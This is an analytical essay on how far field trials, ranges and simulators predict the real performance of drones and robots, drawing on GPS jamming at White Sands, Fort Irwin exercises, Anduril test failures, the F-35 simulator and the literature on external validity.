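| 00:15 | The aircraft hits a mountain between it and the airport |

Three other aircraft reported losing GPS during the same period. The night was clear but moonless. The crew's flight briefing had included the warning about jamming.

The military was jamming GPS, the crew lost GPS, and the aircraft later crashed during a visual approach. The NTSB has not determined the cause, so it is not known whether the jamming contributed. Its final report is due in 2027, according to Funk (2026) in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*. Funk also cites experts who say that the pilots should have been able to land with ground-based navigation aids or by eye. The fire that followed the crash burned more than 31,000 acres (125 square kilometres) and delayed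 the recovery of evidence, according to Rep. Vasquez's office (2026).

According to that night's warning to pilots, GPS might be unavailable within 210 nautical miles (389 kilometres) of the test at 50 feet above the ground, and within 366 nautical miles at 40,000 feet and above. The circle at 50 feet covers about 475,000 square kilometres, which is 57 times the area of White Sands and larger than California. The crash site was about 111 kilometres from the centre.

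Some of this jamming may be a safety measure. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) gives the view of Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at White Sands. He says that some tests there broadcast false GPS signals, and that the Army put powerful jammers around the edge of the range to drown these out before they could mislead civilian aircraft. He thinks the air ambulance probably met this "cover jamming", but the NTSB has not confirmed this. The practice is reasonable up to a point, since a false position may go unnoticed and can be worse than none, but it causes a much wider loss of GPS service.

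Dyer's group has proposed a larger range, but size alone would not solve the problem because no range in the country could contain the area in the warning. Weaker transmitters, mountains that block the signal, as at Andøya, or a site with little air traffic would help more. A quicker way to stop a test would also help more, since normal broadcasts returned more than six minutes after the controller's request. An Army spokesperson declined to comment to Vincent during the investigation. Tests at White Sands continued while it was under way, and the FAA announced another for 20 to 25 July.

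Civilian drones are also exposed to GPS interference. The Department of the Interior warned its drone operators in July that interference could disable autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance, the automatic return home and geofences, which are software boundaries a drone must not cross.

### When safety measures change the machine under test

Geofences and remote shutdown let testers fly an unpredictable machine on a range, but the results then reflect the machine and these safeguards together.

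*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes a Johns Hopkins University system in which a program called the Watchdog runs on board the drone and checks its behaviour against limits that the testers set. These can include forbidden areas, a minimum distance from other vehicles and a maximum bank angle. If the drone breaks a limit, the Watchdog overrides the autonomy software and sends its own commands to the autopilot, for example to circle. A safety officer can change the forbidden areas during the flight.

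Scheidt and colleagues flew the Watchdog on a small fixed-wing drone at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. They set up situations that would lead the drone to break a limit, and they report that the Watchdog prevented the unsafe actions. The flights support the design, but they tested only planned violations by a light aircraft, so they do not justify the paper's phrase "guaranteed safe testing".

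When the Watchdog interrupts a test, testers can't see how it would have ended. Suppose a drone makes 100 flights, completes its task in 70, fails in 10, and has the other 20 cut short. Without the Watchdog, it might have completed all, some or none of those 20, so its success rate would have been between 70 and 90 per cent. If testers leave out the interrupted flights, they get 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent, which is close to the top of that range.

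A limit can also prevent the behaviour being tested. A drone that avoids collisions by banking steeply will look worse if the range caps its bank angle. If the Watchdog turns back a drone that strays towards a forbidden area, and testers record only that it reached the target, the drone will look better than it should.

If a tracking unit and a separate shutdown radio add 150 grams to a one-kilogram drone, hovering takes about 23 per cent more power, which cuts a 30-minute flight to about 24 minutes. The equipment's heat and radio transmissions may also cause faults that the product on sale would not have.

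Jamming trials create a harder conflict between safety and testing. Remote shutdown needs a radio link, so a range may require a drone to land as soon as it loses contact with the safety officer. Under that rule, a drone designed to keep operating without a link can never demonstrate that ability. An onboard monitor avoids this problem because it needs no contact with the ground, and Scheidt and colleagues designed theirs to handle a lost connection. But the monitor still needs the drone's position, and if it relies on GPS, the jammer can disable both the geofence and the drone's navigation. Testers can give the monitor a separate position sensor, provided that the autonomy software cannot read it. Otherwise the drone may navigate through the jamming using a sensor that customers will not have.

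## What a field trial can and cannot show

A field trial can expose faults that nobody thought to look for, which is why teams put up with the expense, the neighbours and the safety equipment. Indoors, engineers can test only the combinations of conditions they think of. On their first day at Fort Irwin, scouts tried to take a Neros Archer drone's carrying case and 11 batteries to an observation post. "Everyone was drained," Specialist Christopher Frank told DefenseScoop, and the team settled on two batteries. An indoor test could have measured how long each battery lasts, but it would not have shown that a steep climb and the soldiers' other equipment would limit how many they carried.

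Real users also change how a machine works. When a ridge cut the Archer's radio link, the scouts sometimes carried its antenna up a hill. Frank accepted that this "might not be the smartest thing", apparently because it could reveal their position. A range test with the antenna on a fixed mast would not measure the delay or danger caused by moving it.

Long exposure matters too. If a fault occurs on average once in 100 flying hours, the chance of seeing it is:

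chance of at least one fault = 1 − e^(−hours / 100)

The chance that a trial reveals the fault is about 10 per cent in 10 hours and 86 per cent in 200 hours. These figures assume that the fault is equally likely whatever the drone's age. But batteries, bearings and connectors wear out, so 200 new drones that fly for an hour each may reveal less than one drone that flies for 200 hours.

### From a failure to a verdict

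People often go straight from "it failed in the field" to "it is not robust". The conclusion needs several premises:

1. The system attempted a task with a known standard of success and missed it.
2. The conditions were among those its makers say it can handle.
3. The machine was in the same state as the ones people will use.
4. Something in the system caused the failure.
5. The failure was more than rare bad luck.

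Some missions end early although nothing has failed. At Fort Irwin, 凤凰网 reports, five small drones flying as a swarm had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior officials had entered the same airspace. In a log that recorded only "mission incomplete", this would look like a failure of the drones. Sharing airspace can also keep flights short. Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range as more than 12 miles (19 kilometres), and Sergeant Bennett had flown it less than half that far. But soldiers had limited time in the shared airspace and chose to make more, shorter flights, so his flights don't show that the drone couldn't go further.

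Anduril can hardly treat a hot day as outside the Bolt-M's intended use, because the US Army has fought in deserts for decades and the company says it had tested the drone in heat. But a maker that has published no operating conditions could exclude a condition after a failure, so buyers have good reason to ask for a list beforehand.

The state of the machine mattered more for the drone made by Theiss, which was over three years old. Its slow launch is weak evidence of how a new drone with fresh batteries would perform, but better evidence of what soldiers will experience, because armies keep equipment for years.

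Whether the system caused a failure depends on what counts as the system. DroneXL (2026) describes an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin in which soldiers got only four of 42 drones into the air because of weak batteries, radio interference and problems generating power. DroneXL argues that the drones worked and the logistics did not. That is fair if the system is the aircraft alone. A commander who needed 42 drones overhead would have to include the chargers and generators, and by that definition the system failed badly. The four drones were still useful, since the 18 soldiers with them accounted for nearly half of all mortar targeting in an eight-day battle. Because that share was already so large, 42 drones could not have increased it tenfold.

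The operators' training also affects what a field trial shows. A drone that soldiers cannot fly after normal training has a defect, even if each crash looks like human error. But if the soldiers in the trial had less training than later users will get, the trial is biased against the drone.

Luck is hard to rule out with few flights. A drone that crashes once in five flights could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

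Most of these premises hold for the Bolt-M's overheating, because the soldiers described a repeated problem and Anduril acknowledged it. The overheating is evidence that this model, as the soldiers flew it, was not robust to long hovering in desert sun. It provides little evidence about autonomy because a person was flying.

### The dispute over Fort Irwin

The 4th Infantry Division kept the makers out of the training area so soldiers would have to fight without contractors' help. This made the exercise more like war, but it also removed the people best able to diagnose a fault. Joe Ailinger, a spokesperson for Teledyne, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, told DefenseScoop he understood there had been very little time to train the operators.

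The Army also had two purposes for the exercise, which called for different designs. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said the exercise was partly a check on vendors' claims, according to 凤凰网. A spokesperson for the exercise said it was meant to let particular units try drones and learn about them. Checking a claim requires trained operators and a fixed task, whereas soldiers can learn a good deal by improvising with unfamiliar equipment.

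| Problem | Account from the field | Maker's account | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt-M overheats | The operator had to keep it moving, and the sun forced it to land | Confirms the problem and is changing cooling, software and procedures | Component temperatures, airspeed and sunlight |
| Rogue 1 is slow to set up and has a 30-second delay | Assembly and packing away took up to 10 minutes | Calls the delay "suspect" and asks what went wrong in set-up | Matching clocks on the drone and the control unit; timed set-ups |
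| Theiss drone launches slowly | It took 10 minutes to get airborne after a long wait for batteries | Launch normally takes under 3 minutes; blames old batteries, lack of training or another company's radio | Battery condition, start-up log and radio errors |

The makers want to sell drones, so they have a reason to blame the operators. The soldiers had less at stake commercially, but they could see only the symptoms. A soldier can tell that a picture arrives late but not whether the camera, the radio or the screen delayed it. The two sides also do not clearly agree on the set-up. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to the Army's new command network, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were connected, and some did not know.

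If the drone logs when it takes each picture, and the radio and control unit log when they receive it, engineers could see where the 30-second delay occurred. A delay that grows as the signal weakens suggests a problem with the link, while a constant delay inside the control unit suggests a problem with its software or settings.

The Army's evaluators used this approach for the command network, pairing soldiers' complaints with the system's digital records to find out why an application had misbehaved. Such records are necessary because different causes can look the same to a user. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that during recent testing, monitoring tools isolated an application that was behaving unusually while investigators worked out whether someone had compromised it. The Army says it collected soldiers' feedback and observers' notes on the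 drones, but neither DefenseScoop nor 凤凰网 mentions anyone comparing these with the drones' flight logs.

Logs from one launch may fit several explanations, so testers would also need repeat trials. They could time launches of the Theiss drone with each combination of new or old batteries and trained or untrained crews. Suppose a trained crew with new batteries takes 3 minutes. Old batteries alone raise this to 5 minutes, lack of training alone raises it to 6, and both together raise it to 10. The combined delay of 7 minutes is 2 minutes more than the sum of the separate delays, perhaps because an untrained crew is slow to recognise a weak battery. In that case, neither the maker nor the soldiers would be wholly right about the cause.

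Comparing success rates takes far more flights. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 70 per cent success, testers need about 62 flights in each condition. A ten-day exercise with shared airspace is unlikely to allow that many for each drone.

The shortened flights could also have made the drones look better than they are, because some may have landed before they had time to overheat.

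### Why a pass on the range may not last

Passing a field trial shows that a system will work in use only if the range resembles use in every way that affects the result. A change of place can invalidate this inference, as in Briefly's account of drones that worked elsewhere and then failed in Hawaii. Organisers can also unintentionally make a range easier than use.

A field trial can overstate a system's robustness if the team chooses the weather. Suppose a drone completes 95 per cent of its flights on calm days and 40 per cent on windy ones, and 30 per cent of days are windy. A team that postpones every windy flight will report a completion rate of 95 per cent, but users who have to fly every day will complete only about 79 per cent of their flights.

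If a field trial's script always sends the target from the north at noon, operators learn to look north, and developers may tune their software to that approach. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Reynolds, who helped design a counter-drone exercise in Washington, D.C., complained that counter-drone systems are "tested in a perfect world scenario" in the desert. The U.S. Army's *Army contributes to DOW-wide augmentation of counter UAS capabilities* describes how his exercise sent drones towards a base from several directions and launched one from inside the base to simulate an insider threat. The surroundings were more realistic than a desert, but the planners still chose the launch points.

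When buyers compare several products, the winner may simply have been lucky. If ten drones each have a true success rate of 70 per cent and each flies ten times, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times. The buyer should fly the winner again before trusting its score.

An opponent who adapts is harder to imitate in a trial than weather. Suppose a defence stops 95 per cent of drones on nine approach routes and 10 per cent on a tenth. In a scripted trial that uses all ten routes equally, it stops 86.5 per cent. An opponent who discovers the weak route will keep using it, and the defence will then stop only 10 per cent. The average matters for weather and other natural conditions, but against a competent enemy the result moves towards the worst case.

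Autonomous systems may be especially vulnerable to opponents who learn their behavior, because they often respond to the same problem in the same way. If a drone always climbs when it loses its link, an opponent can jam it and wait for it to rise into view. A human pilot might notice the trap after losing one drone, but the software will repeat the mistake until somebody changes it.

Fort Irwin's resident opposing force provided some of the pressure a real enemy would apply. Soldiers said its jamming distorted their video until they flew their drones higher. A real enemy might have responded by moving the jammer uphill or shooting at the drones, which were more visible at that height. The opposing force could not do everything an enemy would, and the troops fired blanks.

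More experienced opponents can expose weaknesses that familiar ones do not. 凤凰网 reports that Ukrainian drone pilots defeated a US armoured brigade in an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team*, apparently about the same exercise, says losses were so high that units repeatedly had to "respawn", or rejoin the exercise after being destroyed. The result is evidence about tactics and pilot skill more than about autonomy, and because it comes from one match-up, it can't show how another brigade would have done.

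### Anduril's record

Outsiders have struggled to draw either inference about Anduril, although several of its systems have failed in public view. In November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described an Air Force test summary from that month. A plane released an Altius, a winged drone, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could fly and carry out surveillance. The drone fell 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters gives no cause for either crash, so a fault in the autonomy software, the airframe or the launch could have been responsible.

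The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported a failure that involved autonomy more directly. According to the excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025 when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

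RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* describes the idling as a fail-safe mode. Stopping is often a sensible response to a software fault, but these boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Four sailors warned in a report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, which can also be true, because people can manage a dangerous situation without an accident.

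RazomUA also lists two mishaps from August 2025. A mechanical failure damaged the engine of the Fury, an uncrewed fighter, during a ground test, and a drone crashed in Oregon and started a fire.

Anduril replied that the incidents were isolated examples among hundreds of tests. Spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that test failures are "a natural – and intentional – part" of pushing systems to their limits. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as saying "we do fail … a lot" and reports that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year. Anduril said it had traced the boats' problem to a software fault and fixed it before testing resumed.

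This is a reasonable defence of developmental testing. A company that never breaks a prototype is probably testing too gently. But if every failure counts as useful learning, no test can count against the product, so developers need to say beforehand which tests are meant to find the system's limits and which are meant to show that it works. As Reuters describes it, the first Eglin flight checked basic functions, and Anduril was already describing the Altius as ready for battle.

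The failure rate would be more informative than a list of crashes, but Reuters could not determine it. Prior said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but the company's reply is consistent with very different rates. If the two crashes at issue were the only ones in 2,000 hours, the rate would be one per 1,000 hours, but if there were 20 others, it would be one per 91 hours.

Anduril's evidence of success has similar gaps. The company says that an Army brigade flew its small helicopter drone, the Ghost X, for more than 200 hours and performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it. Chomsky does not report how the company measured effectiveness. The units may also have differed in training and tasks, and the comparison does not show whether another reconnaissance drone would have helped as much. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and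 crashed during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril attributed the crash to a rotor problem that it has since fixed. An Army spokesperson praised the drone's performance in several climates but said that it needed better power management in extreme cold.

Combat in Ukraine was a harder test. Anduril sent about 40 of the original Ghost drones early in the war, and four people told Reuters that the drones struggled against Russian jamming. One source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Prior replied that "everyone was having problems". According to Anduril, early jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent. If other drones struggled too, the Ghost's failures show that it was not robust to those conditions, but not that it was worse than its competitors. The company redesigned it and delivered the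 Ghost X to Ukraine in December 2023.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drone in 2024 because it often lost communications and missed targets, RazomUA reports. Anduril says its drones hit many valuable Russian targets. Both accounts can be true, because if soldiers launch 100 drones and 15 hit, the maker can point to 15 successes while the users look for something better. Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with Altius drones it received later, but the Navy may use them for different tasks, under different jamming and with newer software. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss performance, and without counts of launches and hits, outsiders cannot tell how often the drones worked.

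### A simulator for the F-35

For some questions, a simulator can show more than an outdoor range. The US military needed to know how the F-35 fighter would perform against many modern air-defence systems and enemy aircraft at once. The military's open-air ranges had too few realistic threats, and much of their equipment represented older systems. Flying the aircraft in the open could also let foreign intelligence services record its signals.

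The number of threats matters because their effects do not simply add up. A stealth aircraft reflects less radar energy in some directions than in others, so a pilot facing one radar can try to keep the aircraft's least visible side towards it. With radars on several sides, any turn that hides the aircraft from one may expose it to another. Testing the aircraft against each radar separately would not show this problem.

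The Navy built the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland to provide these conditions. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits that run the aircraft's own software and fly missions against simulated missiles, radars and aircraft. The Pentagon's test office required 64 of these trials for the F-35's operational test. The simulator was years late, and pilots finished the trials in September 2023.

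The test office concluded in its public annual reports that open-air flights could not reproduce the types and density of modern threats, and that it needed the simulator to evaluate the aircraft adequately. It completed its full report in early 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that March. The detailed findings on combat performance are classified, so the public does not know which weaknesses the simulator exposed.

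The simulator depends on intelligence about foreign weapons. If an enemy radar is better than analysts believe, the simulated radar will be too weak in all 64 trials, and running more trials will not correct the error. Simulated aircraft also do not wear out. The test office judged the F-35's reliability from real aircraft, and found that the fleet was still less reliable and less often available than the armed forces expected.

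## When a result carries over from test to deployment

The Pentagon's test office used the F-35 simulator to judge how the aircraft would perform in a hypothetical war. A fire service that buys a drone after watching it fly on a test range makes the same kind of inference on a smaller scale. Both inferences depend on the external validity of the test.

In 1963, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, writing about experiments in education, framed external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect can be generalised to. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, quote this beside a stricter definition from Charles Manski, which requires an experiment's outcomes to have the same distribution as those of the real programme. A drone trial meets Manski's definition only if the drone succeeds as often in use as in the trial. A trial with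 a different success rate could still have external validity in Campbell and Stanley's sense if it established something that holds in use, such as that gusts cause crashes.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that an influential definition from 1979 did not distinguish between two inferences. Testers make the first when they generalise from 50 flights at Yuma to all the flights a drone might make there, and the second when they generalise from Yuma to a forest in Oregon. More flights at Yuma strengthen the first inference but not the second.

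### The argument as premises

Written out in full, the argument from test to deployment runs:

1. The system succeeded in a certain share of its test trials.
2. There were enough trials for that share to be close to its true success rate in test conditions.
3. The test and the deployment agree in every respect that affects success.
4. Therefore the system will succeed about equally often in deployment.

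The third premise, which is the hard one, covers the machine, its software version, the crew, the task, the weather, the ground, the radio conditions, any opponent and the standard of success. An experiment that only tests a theory, like those Mook defended, does not need this premise.

A test result carries over to deployment if the two settings agree in every respect that affects the system's performance, even if they look different. Blue walls in a test hall make no difference to a drone that ignores colour, but moving an object by eight centimetres can make a robot arm fail every time. Test and deployment almost never match this fully, so engineers try to show that the remaining differences are harmless, correct for them, or draw the test conditions from the deployment itself. They can also check how well earlier test results predicted results in deployment.

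### The extrapolator's circle

To know that the third premise is true, testers have to know what affects success in deployment. But if they knew that in enough detail, they could work out the success rate without the test. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extending results from animals to people and from pilot programmes to other populations.

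One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason for doubt. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott notes the odd consequence that extrapolation becomes easier to justify the less anyone knows. A drone maker who had never looked at a customer's weather records would have no reason to doubt that a result from a mild test site applied at the customer's site.

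Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but had no such effect in mice. Liver cancer was also more common in people exposed to it, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could not ethically give people the poison, so they compared how the three species process it. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole path from poison to cancer in people.

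Late stages are especially informative. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that if every effect of a cause must pass through one late stage, researchers can compare the test and target there. If that stage responds the same way in both, earlier differences do not matter.

Engineers could use the same method for heat. Suppose they have shown indoors that a drone avoids obstacles as long as its processor stays below 90 °C, and they want to know whether it will also avoid them in a desert where they cannot yet fly. They could leave the drone in the desert sun with its processor fully loaded and log the processor's temperature. If the temperature settled at 80 °C, they would not need to measure the effects of sunlight, dust in the vents and air temperature separately.

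This check is incomplete because a parked drone lacks the heat from its motors and the airflow from its propellers. Heat can also affect a flight through the battery, the thinner air or a thermal camera, and none of these effects depends on the chip. Steel acknowledges that his method works only if researchers correctly identify where important differences are likely.

Steel's argument shows when a cause in the test is also a cause in the target, so it could support the claim that heat makes failures more likely in deployment too. But it does not show how much more likely, which a buyer usually needs to know.

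Khosrowi also objects that when a programme is new, there is no data on its effects in the target. Researchers had such data in the aflatoxin case, because people had already been exposed and some had fallen ill. But a trial may show that free bed nets reduce malaria, while people elsewhere may use the nets for fishing, and no past data from a place that never had nets would reveal this. There is likewise no field data on a new drone before its first deployment.

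Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for instance by exposing local mosquitoes to the nets, and asking people what they would do, although they may misjudge or misreport it. Both methods would work for drones. The scouts at Fort Irwin who cut their load from 11 batteries to two could probably have told planners beforehand how much they could carry up a hill.

*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) calls Steel's method the best analysis so far but suggests that some extrapolation may work without it. One option is to change the deployment to fit the test. Russo mentions the US auctions of broadcasting licences in the 1990s, for which researchers tested several formats in laboratories. The government then used the format they selected, and the real auction went as expected. A drone operator can do something similar by flying only in conditions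 the test covered.

### Reweighting the conditions

Sometimes test and deployment contain the same conditions in different proportions. Pearl and Bareinboim give a formula for carrying a result across in that case. In its simplest form it is:

success rate in deployment = sum over conditions z of P(success given z) × deployment share of z

This is the weighted average of the success function p(e), except that the success rates come from the test and the weights come from the deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a medical trial in Los Angeles. They reweight its results for each age group to match the older population of New York.

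Suppose a drone succeeds in 95 per cent of flights in calm, cool air, 70 per cent in heat, and 40 per cent in heat with gusts.

| Condition | Success rate | Share of test flights | Contribution | Share of deployment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, cool air | 95% | 80% | 76.0 | 30% | 28.5 |
| Heat | 70% | 15% | 10.5 | 40% | 28.0 |
| Heat with gusts | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 30% | 12.0 |
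| Total | | 100% | **88.5%** | 100% | **68.5%** |

The drone is equally good in both places, but its success rate is 88.5 per cent in testing and 68.5 per cent in deployment. The maker could advertise the first figure while users complained of the second, and both would be honest. Heat with gusts needs its own row because the two may interact, as disturbances did in Sawada and Kasahara's tests.

By the same formula, if the operator grounded the drone in hot, gusty weather, it would succeed in about 81 per cent of the flights it made (56.5 / 70) but complete only 56.5 per cent of the jobs people wanted done, down from 68.5.

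Now suppose that a condition nobody tested, such as freezing rain, makes up 20 per cent of deployment, and the other three share the remaining 80 per cent in the same proportions as before. Those three contribute 0.8 × 68.5 = 54.8 percentage points to the overall success rate. The drone might fail every time in freezing rain or succeed every time, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 54.8 to 74.8 per cent. The width of that range equals the untested condition's share of deployment. More flights in the other three conditions would not narrow it, but a physical argument might. If engineers had good reason to think freezing rain is at least as hard on the drone as heat with gusts, its success rate there would be at most 40 per cent and the overall rate at most 62.8 per cent.

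### When reweighting goes wrong

The formula assumes that the drone's chance of success in a given condition is the same in both places. This fails if the recorded condition is a stand-in for the cause, as when Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as a stand-in for age. Suppose that direct sunlight causes most of a different drone's overheating, but testers record only the air temperature. This drone completes 95 per cent of its hot flights in shade and 50 per cent in full sun. On the range, a fifth of the hot flights are in full sun, so testers record a success rate of 86 per cent in heat. In deployment, nine-tenths are in full sun, and the rate falls to 54.5 per cent. Reweighting by air temperature would miss this drop because it would still use 86 per cent for hot flights.

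Testers can also correct for a difference that doesn't exist. If the deployment site records more hot hours only because its thermometer stands in the sun, they should not adjust the forecast. A site that really is hotter can produce the same temperature records, so testers need to know how the readings were taken.

Another error arises when the machine changes how often a condition occurs. A survey on a day without flights would find little dust at a dry landing site, but a drone stirs up dust when it lands there. Results from tests in dust should therefore be weighted by how often dust occurs when the drone is flying.

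Khosrowi argues that reweighting is also subject to the extrapolator's circle. It corrects for how common a condition is, but not for a change in the condition's effect from one place to another. For example, extra lessons might help pupils at one school but harm them at another where classmates look down on those who need help. Similarly, climbing helps a drone behind a ridge but can make jamming worse. A team that measured the benefit of climbing among ridges and reweighted the result for a plain with jamming could predict a benefit when climbing would actually make performance worse.

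Pearl and Bareinboim want researchers to state openly the assumptions they make when they carry a result over to a new setting. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because researchers seem prudent when they give a general warning but invite criticism when they state an exact assumption. They propose drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every part that may work differently in the new setting. Leaving a part unmarked amounts to claiming that it works the same way in both settings, and others can dispute that claim. If every part is marked, the test result cannot be carried over.

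A drone maker could give buyers a short list of the assumptions it makes in applying its test results to their sites, such as that the cooling works equally well at the buyer's altitude and that the buyer's crews have had the same training as the test crews. A buyer with mountain bases would then know to question the assumption about cooling.

### Sampling conditions or varying them

Reweighting needs a list of conditions, and the list may omit the one that matters. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed representative design, in which the experimenter draws the conditions of an experiment at random from the environment they want to generalise to. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his study of how people judge size. Over four weeks, an experimenter stopped a student at random moments of her day and asked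 her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, which produced a sample of 180 situations from her ordinary life.

Brunswik argued against systematic design, in which experimenters vary one or a few factors and hold the rest constant. He thought it distorted the environment, partly because holding one factor constant can tie two others together. If every object is equally far away, larger objects always make larger images in the eye, so the experimenter can't tell whether people are responding to the size of the object or the size of the image.

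A test that combines every level of every factor separates conditions that occur together in nature and gives each combination equal weight. A drone test that combined every temperature with every type of ground cover would include fresh snow at 43 °C. The equal weights also affect averages like those for the eight models in LIBERO-RIG, since few workplaces will have a worn gripper as often as a shifted camera.

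Brunswik thought psychologists applied a double standard, because they carefully chose which people to study but generalised freely from a handful of situations. Drone trials can have the same fault if they use many pilots but only one site.

A fire service could apply Brunswik's method by drawing 100 hours at random from the coming year and flying a standard task in each. The share of successes would estimate the success rate in deployment without a list of conditions or a theory about which ones matter. Unforeseen conditions would turn up about as often as they do in use. Brunswik argues that such sampling takes account of "occasional major failures" as well as favourable cases (reproduced in Brunswik Society, 2022).

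This avoids much of the extrapolator's circle, but only because the test takes place in the deployment environment. It doesn't help a team whose drone is not yet safe to fly there, or one whose system will operate on Mars.

Systematic design is better than random sampling for testing rare conditions. If a condition occurs 1 per cent of the time over a year, 100 random flights have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, whereas a team with a climatic chamber can create it on the first morning. Systematic design is also better for finding causes. In the example above, gusts came only with heat, so a random sample could not show whether gusts alone would bring the drone down. Testers could find out by turning on fans in a cool hall.

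The results of systematic tests are also easier to reuse. These tests give a separate success rate for each weather condition, and the rates can be reweighted to match the weather where any customer operates. A random sample from one region gives a single success rate for that region's weather.

Brunswik conceded that representative design was laborious and that his study of size did not precisely define the situations it sampled from. The fire service would also have trouble defining them. It could sample from last year's call-outs or from all the fires to which crews would send a drone if they had one, and the two samples might give different results. The problem is worse when a drone faces an enemy, because the mix of situations changes in response to the drone.

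Testers can combine the two designs. Brunswik once used drawn faces that covered every combination of several features except the unrealistic ones. His student Kenneth Hammond studied natural combinations of features indoors. In one study, Hammond and colleagues asked highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 real roads from descriptions. Drone testers could likewise load a year of recorded weather into a simulator, so that heat and gusts coincide as often as they do outdoors. They could also fly in difficult conditions more often than those conditions occur, then use the transport formula to weight the results by how often they actually occur.

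### Measuring carry-over directly

Researchers can also measure how well test results predict real-world results by running the same systems in both settings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this with a small wheeled robot that had to find its way around obstacles. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room to build a copy in a simulator, then ran nine neural networks on the same routes in the room and the simulator. The real robot steered itself while a person watched, using a camera and a laser scanner that gave its position to within about 7 centimetres. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

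Kadian and colleagues summarised the agreement between simulated and real success rates with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. The correlation was only 0.18 with the simulator set up as in a public competition that year. Eight of the nine networks succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

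Much of the mismatch between simulated and real results came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and networks had learned to use this as a short cut. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the settings that gave the best agreement with the real results. The correlation between simulated and real success rose to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the number of pairs of networks ranked in the wrong order in simulation fell from nine to five out of 36.

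The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the settings were chosen using the same nine networks and the same room that were used to measure the agreement. With only nine networks, a correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97, even before allowing for this tuning. The best setting also had no random error in the robot's movements, although real robots have some, which suggests that the simulator's model of that error was wrong.

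Later work supports the main lesson that a simulator has to match the real test in the details that affect success. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared robots' real performance with their scores on a general simulated benchmark and found a correlation of −0.475, so higher scores tended to go with worse real performance. The correlation was 0.895 when the simulations were built to mirror the real set-ups. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) accordingly recommends judging simulators by paired measurements instead of by how realistic their images look.

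### Predicting the ranking and predicting the rate

A test may correctly show which of two robots is better and still be far off on how often either will succeed. Here are invented success rates for four robots, with the predictions of two simulators:

| Robot | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| C | 88% | 92% | 44% |
| D | 90% | 86% | 45% |

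Simulator 1's rates are all within 5 percentage points of the real ones, but it wrongly ranks C above D. Simulator 2 gets the order right but halves every rate. Its correlation with the real rates is 1, compared with 0.995 for Simulator 1. Simulator 2 is more useful to a buyer choosing between C and D, and Simulator 1 to a planner who needs to know how many robots to order.

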